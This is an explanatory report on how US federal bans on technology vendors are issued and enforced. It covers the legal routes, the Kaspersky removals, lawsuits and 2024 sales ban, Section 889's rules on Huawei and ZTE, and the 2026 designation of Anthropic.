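# How US Government Bans on Technology Vendors Spread Across Agencies, from Kaspersky to Anthropic

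## How the US government bars a technology vendor

The US government can bar a technology company from selling to federal agencies, and can order agencies to remove its products, when officials conclude that those products threaten national security. Since 2017 officials have taken such measures against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky; the Chinese telecommunications equipment makers Huawei and ZTE; TikTok, the video app developed by the Chinese company ByteDance; the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek; and, in 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models. Officials often base these measures on a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that buying from a company could let someone sabotage, spy on or disrupt government systems. An exclusion order stops new purchases, while a removal order requires agencies to take out products they already use.

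Different officials issue these bans under different laws, so one department may remove a product while another keeps buying it. How far a ban spreads beyond the office that issued it depends on the law officials use and on a lot of administrative work afterwards.

### Who buys, and who can forbid

Federal agencies buy and run their own technology. Each has contracting officers, who sign its contracts, and a chief information officer, who oversees its networks. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates shared contracts that other agencies can order from.

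Congress has also split authority over security. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sets requirements for civilian agencies. The Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, is responsible for military systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the most sensitive intelligence systems. Separate rules govern national security systems, which are federal information systems that serve intelligence, military command or weapons. The U.S. Code also gives a separate power to exclude vendors from intelligence purchases.

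The agencies share a rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Contracting officers put its standard clauses into their contracts, and those clauses turn a ban on what the government buys into a duty for the companies that sell to it. Officials can impose a ban in six main ways.

| Route | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Does it reach contractors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | Congress, normally with the President's signature | The agencies that the act covers, usually the whole executive branch | Yes, once a FAR clause carries it into contracts |
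| Binding Operational Directive | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Civilian agencies, for their own systems | Only those that run a system for an agency; others need a separate purchasing rule |
| Order recommended by the Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC) | The Director of National Intelligence, or the head of the Defense or Homeland Security Department | The agencies and systems under the issuing official | Yes, through a FAR clause |
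| One agency head's exclusion | The head of any agency (Section 4713), or the Secretary of Defense or a military service secretary (Section 3252) | That agency's own purchases | Yes, on the contracts concerned, where the agency can refuse a subcontractor |
| Presidential instruction | The President | The executive agencies that the President addresses | Not by itself; agencies must change or end their contracts |
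| Commerce Department ban on sales | The Secretary of Commerce | The vendor, which may no longer sell the product in the United States | Yes, as customers, like every other buyer in the country |

An act of Congress is the firmest of these ways to bar a vendor, but it still needs a purchasing rule. Section 1634 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2018 prohibited federal use of Kaspersky products from October 1, 2018. To put that prohibition into contracts, the agencies that write the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) added a subpart on Kaspersky and a matching contract clause in June 2018, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Use of Products and Services of Kaspersky Lab* (2018). Homeland Security had already ordered civilian agencies to remove the software from their systems. That directive applied only to agencies, and the new rule extended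 the ban to contractors, according to PubKGroup's *New Federal Contracting Rule Cuts Off Kaspersky*.

The FASC, an interagency body that Congress created in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), can only recommend orders against a vendor. Under the U.S. Code's *Functions and authorities*, the three officials in the table each decide whether to issue an order for their own part of the government. A vendor is excluded governmentwide only if their orders together cover the whole government. GSA and other managers of shared contracts must then help by removing the vendor from those contracts.

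Section 4713, from the same act, lets the head of an agency exclude a vendor from that agency's purchases, normally after its chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly recommend it. A presidential instruction can cover every agency at once, as the one against Anthropic did in February 2026, but each agency has to carry it out by cancelling accounts and amending contracts. The Commerce ban applies to the seller. It is separate from Commerce's export controls, which briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

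### From decision to removal

Between the decision and a clean system lie six tasks, and a ban can stall at any of them.

Officials have to publish an order barring a vendor, unless it is a Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC) order, which they may withhold. The council's regulations, in FindLaw's copy, forbid agencies to release an order publicly without the council's approval. Contractors look for published orders in the System for Award Management, the government's database of registered vendors. For orders missing from that database, contracting officers follow their own agency's procedures, and contractors can obey such an order only if an agency tells them about it.

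Someone then has to find the product, which is hard when it is software or a component inside another company's goods. The current text of FAR Part 40, on the government's *FAR Overhaul* site, defines a Kaspersky article to include anything that contains a component with Kaspersky code. How thoroughly a contractor must look currently depends on the ban, according to LexBlog's *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (2026). A rule the FAR Council proposed in June 2026 would set one standard, a "reasonable inquiry". The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026) explains that this inquiry covers accessible information the company already has and requires no internal or outside audit. Such an inquiry could miss a banned component that nobody has documented.

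The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2023) extended the TikTok ban to phones that contractors' employees own, but only if the employees use them to perform the contract.

The ban must then be written into contracts. Agencies have been adopting a rewritten FAR one part at a time through "class deviations" (formal permissions to depart from the standing text), according to Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*. DHS's deviation replaced the separate Kaspersky, Section 889, TikTok and FASCSA clauses with a single one. Section 889 is the part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 that targets Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese firms.

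The same contract clause can enforce different bans at different agencies. Unless the office that wants the purchase instructs otherwise, civilian contracts carry Homeland Security's FASCSA orders and Pentagon contracts carry the Pentagon's. If one agency pays for a contract that another signs, the paying agency determines which orders apply. A new order does not automatically become part of an existing contract. The office that wants the product must first determine that the contract needs updating, and the contracting officer then has up to six months to amend it. An officer who misses the deadline must put the reason in the contract file, so a delay can be lawful and require fairly little of the officer.

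The eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, defines a removal order as one that requires agencies to take named products out of their information systems. An exclusion order does not require this, so an agency can keep running a program it installed years ago until the license ends or someone orders its removal.

Agencies can also ask for a waiver, which lets them keep buying or using a barred product. Under a FASCSA order, the agency sends a written request to the official who issued the order. The request may cover the whole agency, a class of purchases, or just the time the agency needs to comply. The agency must give a compelling justification, such as harm to a critical mission, and describe any other steps it will take to reduce the risk. A waiver can let one program keep a product that is banned across the rest of its department.

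Finally, someone should check that agencies have complied. The section of law that requires agencies to follow FASCSA orders provides for no inspections or penalties. It does require the officials who issue the orders to review them every year, but that review covers whether an order should stand, not whether agencies have followed it. Much of the detection falls to contractors, who must report any banned products they discover. The 2026 proposal would give them 72 hours to report under every ban, and would require prime contractors, but not subcontractors, to search the vendor database each quarter for new orders.

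### Section 3252

The Pentagon has its own power to exclude vendors under Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the power grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 that the globalization of the information technology industry had left military networks open to attack through their suppliers. Senators worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code. Congress enacted the power as Section 806 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2011 and moved it into the permanent code in 2018.

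The U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" could sabotage a "covered system", maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert the system in order to spy on it, shut it down or degrade it. These acts could occur at any stage from design to maintenance.

Congress did not define "adversary". The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", which suggests that the drafters had foreign enemies and criminals in mind, though "other hostile elements" could be read more broadly. The word matters because Section 4713 has no equivalent and covers the risk of damage by "any person", including the extraction of data. The Pentagon invoked both sections against Anthropic in March 2026, and whether an American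 company that openly refuses contract terms can be an adversary became one of the main points in dispute.

Before using Section 3252 the Secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials and then make findings in writing:

- that the department needs the exclusion to lower the supply chain risk and so keep the country secure;
- that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available;
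- if the Secretary plans to withhold information about the decision, that disclosure would do national security more harm than secrecy would.

The Secretary must also send the armed services and appropriations committees of Congress a notice that summarizes the risk assessment and discusses the milder measures the department considered. If the Secretary invokes the power to withhold information, a company cannot challenge the exclusion through a bid protest, the usual complaint of a losing bidder, at the Government Accountability Office or in federal court.

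These safeguards were stricter until December 2024. The statute then required the Pentagon's acquisition chief and chief information officer to issue a joint recommendation finding a "significant" risk, based on a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security. Congress replaced these requirements with the duty to consult and removed a limit on how far down the hierarchy the Secretary could delegate the decision. The Pentagon has not updated its own regulation, which still requires the joint recommendation and the intelligence assessment, so an official who follows only the statute can break the department's rules.

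The power is narrow. It applies to covered systems, meaning national security systems, and to information technology bought for inclusion in them. It leaves out routine administrative systems such as payroll, finance and personnel, unless they hold classified information. The authorized actions all concern purchasing and do not include removing installed products. The Pentagon may exclude a vendor that fails a qualification standard or scores badly on supply chain risk, refuse a subcontractor, or direct a prime contractor to drop one, but only if the solicitation or contract already contains a supply chain requirement.

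The section also does not extend to other departments. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in it that lets the Secretary exclude a company from work for other agencies, or make every defense contractor stop dealing with that company. The Pentagon's regulation exempts equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to a contract, so the section would not cover a shipbuilder that uses a barred AI model to draft its advertising.

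Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, had read the section the same way months earlier in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*. They concluded that it addresses only risks in products and services bound for the Pentagon, but warned that officials could enforce a wider ban informally. They also wrote that the Pentagon had earlier used Section 3252 against Kaspersky and Huawei. The public record suggests otherwise, since the FAR bases its Kaspersky ban on Section 1634 and its Huawei ban on Section 889. The Pentagon may still have used Section 3252 without publishing the fact, because it has the power to withhold information.

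### Suspension and debarment

Debarment, under Part 9 of the FAR, is an older way to shut out a contractor. It bars a company from federal contracts across the executive branch because of something the company has done, such as fraud or a serious breach of contract, and it normally lasts no more than three years. Suspension is the temporary version, used during an investigation or prosecution.

In both suspension and debarment, the agency must tell the company its reasons and let it respond. If important facts are genuinely disputed, the company can generally get a hearing with witnesses. A suspension takes effect immediately, before the company responds, while a debarment becomes final only after the company has had a chance to respond. Contractors also may not give a debarred firm a subcontract worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason, although off-the-shelf commercial products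 are exempt.

An exclusion under Section 3252 is based on a prediction of what an adversary might do, and the statute gives the company no prior notice or hearing. The California court supposed that Congress omitted these protections because most hostile suppliers would be foreign actors without due process rights. Congress relied instead on checks inside the government, through the written findings and the notice to its own committees. FASC orders fall between the two models because the council must notify a company of its recommendation and allow 30 days for a reply before any order is issued.

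The Constitution can require more procedural protections than the statute does. In August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The judges held that before listing a company, the government must notify it, disclose the unclassified material behind the label and accept a written rebuttal, unless the government shows a particular need for urgency. Nine days later the California court applied the same rule to Section 3252. It added that many designations without prior notice would remain lawful, because the threat was urgent or because the target was a foreign actor with no due process rights.

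## Kaspersky: from one directive to a nationwide sales ban, 2017 to 2024

The US government used three of the six routes in turn against Moscow-based Kaspersky Lab: a Homeland Security directive, an act of Congress and a Commerce Department ban on sales. The GSA took a smaller step first, in July 2017, and each later step covered something the earlier ones had left out. By the end of September 2024, Kaspersky could no longer sell antivirus software to anyone in the United States.

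| Date | Measure | What it newly covered | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | GSA drops Kaspersky from its purchasing lists | New orders through GSA's contracts | Other purchases, and copies already in use |
| September 2017 | Binding Operational Directive 17-01 | Kaspersky-branded products on civilian agencies' systems | National security systems; Kaspersky code in other companies' products |
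| December 2017, in force October 2018 | Section 1634 | Every federal agency and system; any product with Kaspersky code in it | Private buyers |
| June 2018 | FAR clause | Companies that sell to the government | Those companies' private business |
| June 2024, in full force that September | Commerce Department ban | All other customers in the United States | Training and purely informational services |

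### The purchasing lists

Many security agencies, including the Pentagon and Homeland Security, had removed Kaspersky software from their networks years before 2017, according to Nextgov's *Government Has Completed Phase Two of Kaspersky Ban* (2017). Other departments kept buying it. Jeanette Manfra, the Homeland Security official who oversaw civilian cybersecurity, explained why in testimony published in the House Science Committee's *Bolstering the Government's Cybersecurity* (2018). She had learned of concerns about Kaspersky around 2014. Agencies that could receive classified briefings removed the software, but many civilian agencies had no way to use classified information in purchasing decisions, and civilian purchasing was based mainly on the lowest price.

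The warnings became public in the spring of 2017. Senator Marco Rubio asked six intelligence chiefs whether they would install Kaspersky on their own computers, and all six said no. The D.C. Circuit described the exchange in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), its ruling on appeal in the company's later lawsuits.

GSA removed Kaspersky from its list of approved vendors on July 11, 2017, according to the Center for Internet Security's *DHS Issues Binding Operational Directive on Kaspersky Products* (2017). NASA, which runs another shared technology contract, deleted the products from its catalog the same month and installed filters to keep them from being relisted. Agencies could still use Kaspersky products bought outside GSA's contracts, Fortune (2017) reported, and no agency had to uninstall anything.

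### The directive and its clock

On September 13, 2017, Acting Secretary of Homeland Security Elaine Duke issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01. The text, in CISA's *BOD 17-01* (CISA is Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency), gave agencies three deadlines:

- Within 30 days, search every system and report which Kaspersky products were there, on how many devices, and how the agency had looked.
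- Within 60 days, submit a removal plan with a timeline, the costs, any replacement products and any contracts with Kaspersky.
- At 90 days, begin removal, and then report progress every 30 days until the work was complete.

The directive set no deadline for finishing the removal. The 90 days also gave Kaspersky time to respond. Homeland Security invited a written response by early November, granted an extra week, and could change its instructions if the company produced new information. It made the directive final in December.

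The directive did not cover national security systems or certain other Pentagon and intelligence agency systems, because federal law puts them outside Homeland Security's authority. The exemption made little practical difference. Essye Miller, the Pentagon's deputy chief information officer for cybersecurity, testified that the military had issued an order on August 3, six weeks before the directive, to deal with the threat on its networks. The Pentagon later searched for the listed products and found none.

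The directive also did not address Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products or two Kaspersky services, Threat Intelligence and Security Training. The exemption for embedded code mattered much more than the one for military systems.

### What agencies found

Manfra gave Congress the first results on November 14, 2017. Of 102 agencies, 96 had reported. The other six were very small, some with only six to ten employees, and Homeland Security was helping them search. About 15 percent of the agencies that reported, or roughly 14, had found Kaspersky on their systems. Some had already begun removing it. A couple had missed the deadline for removal plans, which had passed just before the hearing.

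Even this small amount took effort to find, because agencies had often acquired the software without choosing it. Manfra believed most copies had come bundled with other purchases, such as new computers with antivirus software already installed. NASA, for example, had used Symantec as its standard antivirus program since 2010, and its procurement office had no record of buying Kaspersky. Yet between 2013 and August 2017 the agency found and removed Kaspersky products on a small number of machines. NASA's chief information officer, Renee Wynn, said that until the agency adopted newer monitoring tools, it had only a fragmented view of its network, which had more than 160,000 components.

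Contractors were even harder to track. The directive covered systems that a contractor ran for an agency, but Homeland Security knew about such a system only if the agency reported it. Manfra said she felt very confident about the largest agencies but probably did not have full insight into every contractor.

Agencies removed Kaspersky's software fairly quickly. By April 2018 every civilian agency had told Homeland Security that it had no Kaspersky-branded products or had removed them, according to *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO looked closely at 12 agencies. Ten had found no Kaspersky products, one had removed them before its plan was due, and the last finished on December 6, 2017, a week before agencies had to start. Removal was probably easy because Kaspersky's antivirus was simple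 to identify, few agencies had it, and rival products could do the same job. In 2016, Homeland Security had told agencies to fix vulnerable network devices within 45 days, and they finished two years late, partly because they had to replace old or mission-critical equipment.

The record of compliance, however, relies on agencies' own reports. The directive had provided for independent checks, and Manfra had described sensors that could detect agency computers contacting Kaspersky's servers. GAO found that Homeland Security did not independently validate the removals. Officials told GAO that their scans could not see inside agency networks and that they lacked the staff to inspect by hand. The department also could not punish an agency that ignored the order. "We don't have the authority to slap some fine on," Manfra said, as quoted in FCW's *DHS grapples with cyber enforcement* (2019). She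 told Congress that no agency had needed enforcement so far, and that agencies that fell behind usually lacked resources.

### Section 1634 and the hidden code

Congress was already working on a broader ban. In July 2017 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed barring Kaspersky only from the Pentagon. Senator Jeanne Shaheen then offered an amendment extending the ban to every federal agency, and a version of it became Section 1634 of the defense act. President Trump signed the act on December 12, 2017, according to Fortune's *Donald Trump Signs Federal Ban on Kaspersky Lab Software* (2017).

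Section 1634 prohibits federal use of any hardware, software or services that Kaspersky developed or provided "in whole or in part". It has no exemption for national security systems. Because of the words "in part", it also covers another manufacturer's firewall if it contains Kaspersky code. Agencies had until October 1, 2018 to comply.

Agencies could not simply scan for Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products. Kaspersky had licensed the code to scores of companies, and in May 2018 The Daily Beast's *US Government Can't Get Controversial Kaspersky Lab Software Off Its Networks* reported that officials were finding it in routers and firewalls. The partners on Kaspersky's website included D-Link, Check Point and Allied Telesis, a major government supplier. Juniper Networks said its older products might have included the code, though customers had to switch it on. Congress had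 provided no money to replace equipment, and one official predicted the job would take "way longer than a year". Five congressional sources told the outlet they were worried about how Homeland Security was handling the hardware problem, and many of them doubted agencies would meet the deadline.

At a hearing the same month, Shaheen said that all agencies had complied with the directive. Both accounts can be right, since the directive covered only products with Kaspersky's name on them. Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen said at the same hearing that contractors were still searching their systems and that many suppliers "weren't even aware that they had Kaspersky on their systems", according to The Washington Times (2018). She wanted to be able to suspend a contract as soon as a concern arose. The FAR clause that followed in June gave suppliers a legal reason to find out what was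 in their goods.

The government did not remove all Kaspersky software by the deadline. Ten months later, in August 2019, Forbes' *Kaspersky Software Lingers On Sensitive Government Systems 2 Years After U.S. Ban* described research into traffic between customers' networks and servers that Kaspersky controls. The researchers still saw the software on government networks, including some military ones. They said a few employees might have installed it themselves, but thought most of it was inside products that American companies had sold to the government under their own names.

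### The lawsuits

Kaspersky sued over both bans. In December 2017 it challenged the directive under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review agency decisions, and in February 2018 it challenged Section 1634 as unconstitutional. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed both cases on May 30, 2018 (*Kaspersky Lab, Inc. et al v. Department of Homeland Security et al*, 2018). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit affirmed her decision that November.

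The suit against Homeland Security's directive failed because federal courts do not hear a claim when winning would not remedy the plaintiff's injury. Section 1634 prohibited everything the directive did and more, so Kaspersky would have remained shut out even if a court had struck the directive down. Congress's wider ban had, in effect, protected the directive from review.

The constitutional suit relied on the clause that forbids Congress to pass a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial. The English Parliament used such acts to sentence people to death, but American courts also apply the clause to lesser penalties, including confiscation and exclusion from a profession. A law violates the clause if it both singles someone out and punishes them. The government conceded that Section 1634 singled out Kaspersky and did not dispute that the clause protects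 companies, so the remaining question was whether losing the government as a customer amounted to punishment.

Courts consider what the law does, whether it resembles historical punishments, and whether Congress meant to punish. The D.C. Circuit gave most weight to what the law does. A burden far out of proportion to a law's stated purpose can suggest that the purpose is a pretext, but the fit does not have to be perfect. The judges saw the Kaspersky ban as an ordinary response to a security risk. Experts had warned Congress that Russia could use Kaspersky's products to enter federal computers with or without the company's help, and Congress did not have to wait for proof of harm.

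Kaspersky named several milder options that Congress could have chosen:

- **Debarment.** The company would have had the procedural protections of the FAR. The court answered that debarment stops future contracts but leaves installed software in place, and does not fully prevent contractors from using the product. Kaspersky would have lost its federal sales anyway.
- **An expiry date.** The court thought this would protect federal systems less well.
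- **A condition that Kaspersky leave Russia.** This would have exchanged one heavy burden for another.

The company also objected that Congress had not banned other security firms that did business in Russia. The court accepted this but held that Congress could reasonably see Kaspersky's ties as different in degree and kind. It compared the case to a law that gave the government custody of President Nixon's papers but no other president's, which the Supreme Court had upheld because only his papers needed urgent attention. Section 1634 also ordered the Pentagon to review how the government removes suspect products generally, which suggested that Congress was dealing with the most pressing case first.

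Kaspersky cited as precedents laws that had barred Confederate sympathizers and communists from certain occupations, and argued that Congress had likewise branded it disloyal. The judges replied that those laws had targeted people, while a company's reputation is a financial asset, and that Kaspersky could still sell security software around the world. They called Section 1634 "no more than a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". They left open the possibility that a different law could brand a corporation severely enough to count as punishment. The evidence of motive was thin. It consisted of an op-ed and a press release by Shaheen in which she said she wanted to protect federal systems.

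The court used the congressional record only to establish what Congress had heard, and its ruling did not settle whether the accusations against Kaspersky were true.

### The evidence and Kaspersky's reply

Homeland Security gave three public reasons for its directive: certain Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence; Russian law let the intelligence services compel the company's help and intercept communications crossing Russian networks; and antivirus software has such broad access to a computer that an attacker controlling it could do great damage. These reasons described what Russia could do through Kaspersky and included no instance of Russia having done it. When the chairman of the House Science Committee asked Manfra whether Kaspersky products had led to a breach, she said the department did not have conclusive evidence of one and was still reviewing the question.

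Kaspersky Lab (2018) built its complaint around that admission. It said that no court had ruled against it or convicted it of a crime, and that officials had conceded they lacked conclusive evidence. The company also offered its source code for inspection. Manfra said that a code review would not be enough. She did not explain why, but antivirus software updates itself constantly, so a review would reveal little about the next update.

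The nearest thing to a public example came in October 2017, when the New York Times reported that Russian government hackers had used Kaspersky software to search computers for the code names of American intelligence programs, and that Israeli intelligence had discovered this. The hackers reportedly stole classified files that a National Security Agency (NSA) worker kept on his home computer. Manfra would not confirm the story but agreed that, if true, it would be evidence of ties to the Russian government.

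Kaspersky gave a different account. It said its software had correctly identified an NSA hacking tool as malicious and uploaded the archive containing it, along with classified documents. The company said its founder, Eugene Kaspersky, then ordered researchers to delete their copy, and that it was shared with nobody. It suggested Russia might have obtained the files through a pirated copy of Microsoft Office on the same computer, according to ITPro's *Kaspersky loses Court of Appeals battle to reverse US government ban*. By its account, the worker had switched off his antivirus to install Office, and the program used to unlock it contained a backdoor. The public record does not establish which account is right. Even in Kaspersky's version, its software had copied classified American documents from a customer's computer to the company, which was the ability that worried officials.

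### The 2024 sales ban

In 2018 the D.C. Circuit stressed that the government was ending only its own use of Kaspersky and that every other customer remained free to buy. Ending private sales required another power, which President Trump created in 2019 with Executive Order 13873. The order allows the Commerce Department to prohibit technology transactions that involve a foreign adversary and pose an undue risk to the country. Kaspersky was the first company to face a final ban under the order, according to Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024).

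The Commerce Department took nearly three years to decide the Kaspersky case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024). The Justice Department referred the company to Commerce in August 2021. Commerce issued a subpoena nine months later, met with Kaspersky twice in 2022, and sent it a proposed ban in October 2023. Kaspersky replied in writing in January 2024, and Commerce made its decision in June.

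For much of the seven years between GSA's step and the sales ban, the government therefore had no proceeding open against Kaspersky. It barred the company from federal systems, on paper, in five months. The executive order came about a year and a half later, and the Justice Department did not use it for more than two years after that. Commerce gave no reason for the second delay. Once the case began, much of the time went to steps such as a subpoena, a proposed decision and a reply to the company's offers to reduce the risk, none of which the directive or the statute had required before taking effect.

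The reasoning had changed little since 2017, but Commerce set it out in more detail. Kaspersky did not dispute that it was subject to Russian jurisdiction or that it had to comply with requests from the Federal Security Service, Russia's domestic intelligence agency. It argued that staff in Russia could see only data that was aggregated or could not be traced to a person, and that safeguards kept malicious code out of its products. Commerce replied that Kaspersky's managers could change internal data policies at will and that its engineers could build weaknesses into the code. Kaspersky's license terms listed device identifiers and location among the data it collected. Russia would not need to insert malware, since Kaspersky could tell it which devices had which flaws, or withhold updates from chosen customers.

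Kaspersky offered to change its American operations and staffing. Commerce rejected the offer because foreign employees, including those in Russia, would still have had technical access. It also set aside how well the software worked, because a product could protect customers from ordinary viruses and still give Russia a way to harm the United States.

The ban took effect in two stages. From July 20, 2024, Kaspersky could make no new agreements with American customers. From September 29, it could no longer send updates to existing ones, and nobody in the country could resell its security software or build it into other products. Commerce did not order customers to uninstall the software, but antivirus software without updates soon stops recognizing new threats, which gave them a strong reason to replace it. The rule against building it into other products targeted the source of the hidden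 Kaspersky code that agencies had been searching for since 2018. Anyone who broke the ban risked civil penalties, or criminal ones for a willful violation, whereas Homeland Security could not fine an agency.

Commerce exempted threat intelligence, training and consulting services that are purely informational or educational from the new ban, although CISA's page on the 2017 directive describes the ban as having no exceptions. Section 1634 has no such exemption, so federal agencies still may not use these services.

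Alongside the ban, Commerce restricted exports to Kaspersky entities over their cooperation with Russian military and intelligence authorities, and the Treasury sanctioned 12 senior executives, according to Nixon Peabody's *Final determination prohibiting Russian Kaspersky software* (2024). The accusation of cooperation went further than Homeland Security's in 2017, which cited ties and what Russian law could compel Kaspersky to do.

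The security firm Bitsight looked for computers that still contacted Kaspersky's update servers after the September 29 deadline. It found that about 40 percent of the American organizations that had used the products before then were still using them, according to it-daily's *Kaspersky products still in use in the USA despite ban*. Nineteen of these were government institutions, possibly including state and local bodies, which no federal ban had covered until that year.

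## Huawei, ZTE and Section 889, 2012 to 2025

Chinese telecommunications equipment was harder to exclude than Kaspersky's antivirus, a single kind of product that few agencies had. Agencies and their contractors used the Chinese equipment in routers, security cameras and phones, sometimes under another company's name. Section 889, which became law in August 2018, barred federal purchases from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese firms. It also barred agencies from contracting with companies that use those firms' equipment, which restricted contractors' own operations more than any federal purchasing ban on Kaspersky had. However, agencies could keep equipment they had already installed.

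### The 2012 report and the years of separate choices

In February 2011 Huawei published an open letter to the US government that denied any security problem and asked for a full investigation. This led to the House Intelligence Committee's *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues* (2012), which covered both Huawei and ZTE and argued that China had the means, opportunity and motive to use telecommunications companies for malicious purposes. Pennington (2012) reported in *US panel* that the committee wanted regulators to block American mergers and acquisitions by the two firms and the government to keep their equipment out of its systems. The committee also advised contractors on sensitive programs to exclude the equipment.

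The committee report was not binding, and for six years agencies mostly decided for themselves. A 2013 spending law made four of them (Commerce, Justice, NASA and the National Science Foundation) assess the spying risk before buying certain Chinese-made systems. In late 2017 Congress barred the Pentagon from using Huawei and ZTE equipment in nuclear command and homeland defense systems. Fort Leonard Wood, an Army base in Missouri, took down its cameras made by Hikvision, another Chinese firm, around the start of 2018, but other bases kept theirs. In May 2018 the Pentagon stopped stores on its bases from selling Huawei and ZTE phones.

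### What Section 889 forbids

Part A of Section 889, in force since August 13, 2019, forbids agencies to buy any equipment, system or service that uses the barred equipment as a "substantial or essential component" or as critical technology, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Section 889 Update First Wave of Acquisition Prohibitions Take Effect* (2019). Part B, in force since August 13, 2020, forbids agencies to sign, extend or renew a contract with a company that uses the barred equipment, even if that use is unrelated to the company's government work, as the law firm Venable (2020) pointed out. A related provision stops recipients of federal grants and loans from spending that money on the equipment.

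The ban covers all telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It also covers video surveillance and telecommunications equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, but only when it is used for public safety, the security of government buildings, the surveillance of critical infrastructure or other national security purposes. The same rules apply to equipment from the five companies' subsidiaries and affiliates. The Secretary of Defense can add other firms that he reasonably believes have ties to the Chinese government.

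GAO's *Selected Agencies Have Taken Steps to Address Risks of Equipment* (2026) explains that the FAR treats a component as substantial or essential if the equipment, system or service could not work properly without it. The component's price and size are irrelevant. Congress exempted services that connect to another company's network, for example through roaming, and equipment that can neither route users' data nor make it visible.

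The agencies that write the FAR published the contract rule for Part B, *Prohibition on Contracting With Entities Using Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services* (Federal Register, 2020), on July 14, 2020, only 30 days before it took effect. Before bidding, a company must make a reasonable inquiry into who made its equipment, which requires no audit, and state whether it "does" or "does not" use barred equipment (LexBlog, 2020). The company does not have to answer for its parent or its subsidiaries, according to *U.S. Government Issues Section 889 Part B Interim Rule* (Ring, 2020). A second rule that August made the statement annual (Federal Register, 2020).

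### A contractor with one router

Suppose an engineering firm designs runways for the Air Force and has a branch office that works only for private developers. That office connects to the internet through a single Huawei router.

The firm sells designs, and the router plays no part in them, so Part A is no obstacle. Part B applies because the branch's network cannot work without the router, which makes the router an essential component of a system the firm uses. All the office's traffic passes through it, so the exception for equipment that cannot route data does not apply. The firm must answer "does", and without a waiver the Air Force cannot give it a new contract or extend its current one.

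The firm can solve this cheaply by replacing the router, and can then truthfully answer "does not". If it finds barred equipment while performing a contract, it must report the discovery within one business day, according to JD Supra's *Contractors Beware*.

Small changes to the facts change the answer:

- If the router belongs to the firm's subsidiary, the firm can answer "does not".
- If the firm has no record of who made the router, a reasonable inquiry may find nothing, and the firm can give a wrong answer in good faith.
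- If the router belongs to a subcontractor, it does not disqualify the firm, because contractors do not have to pass Part B on to their subcontractors.
- If the device is a Hikvision camera over the branch's front door, the firm can argue that it does not use the camera for any of the security purposes in the statute.

Section 889 restricts purchases and contracts, not the use of equipment agencies already own. The Air Force could therefore keep using a Huawei router it bought in 2017, even though using the same router would disqualify a contractor under Part B. Part B has an unusually long reach, and the California court found nothing like it in Section 3252 when it considered the Pentagon's 2026 measures against Anthropic.

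### Huawei's lawsuit

Huawei sued in federal court in Texas in March 2019, arguing, as Kaspersky had, that Congress had passed a bill of attainder. Judge Amos Mazzant ruled for the government in February 2020, relying on the D.C. Circuit's Kaspersky decision. In his view, Congress had decided how to spend federal money and had not punished Huawei, which had no right to federal business.

Huawei had a somewhat better argument than Kaspersky, because Part B goes beyond the government's own purchases and gives private companies a reason to drop Huawei too. But companies that did not want federal contracts could still buy from Huawei.

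### Who got waivers

Congress created two kinds of waiver. The head of an agency could grant a one-time waiver if a company asked for it, gave a compelling justification and supplied a plan for phasing out the equipment. These waivers had to end within two years of each part taking effect, which meant August 2021 for Part A and August 2022 for Part B. The Director of National Intelligence can also grant a waiver after finding that it is in the national security interest. The statute sets no time limit on these waivers and does not require a phase-out plan.

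The known waivers from the Director went to three departments and agencies:

| Who asked | What it covered | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, August 2020 | Suppliers of low-risk goods and services, such as food and clothing | To September 30, 2020 |
| Pentagon, September 2020 | Listed categories of low-risk purchases that the military needed | To September 30, 2022 |
| US Agency for International Development (USAID), 2020 | Phone and internet services for work overseas | To September 30, 2020, then extended to September 30, 2022 |
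| USAID, 2021 | Work in countries with no phone or internet provider that complied | To 2028 |
| Justice Department | Phones for countries where only this equipment works on the local networks | Dates not published |

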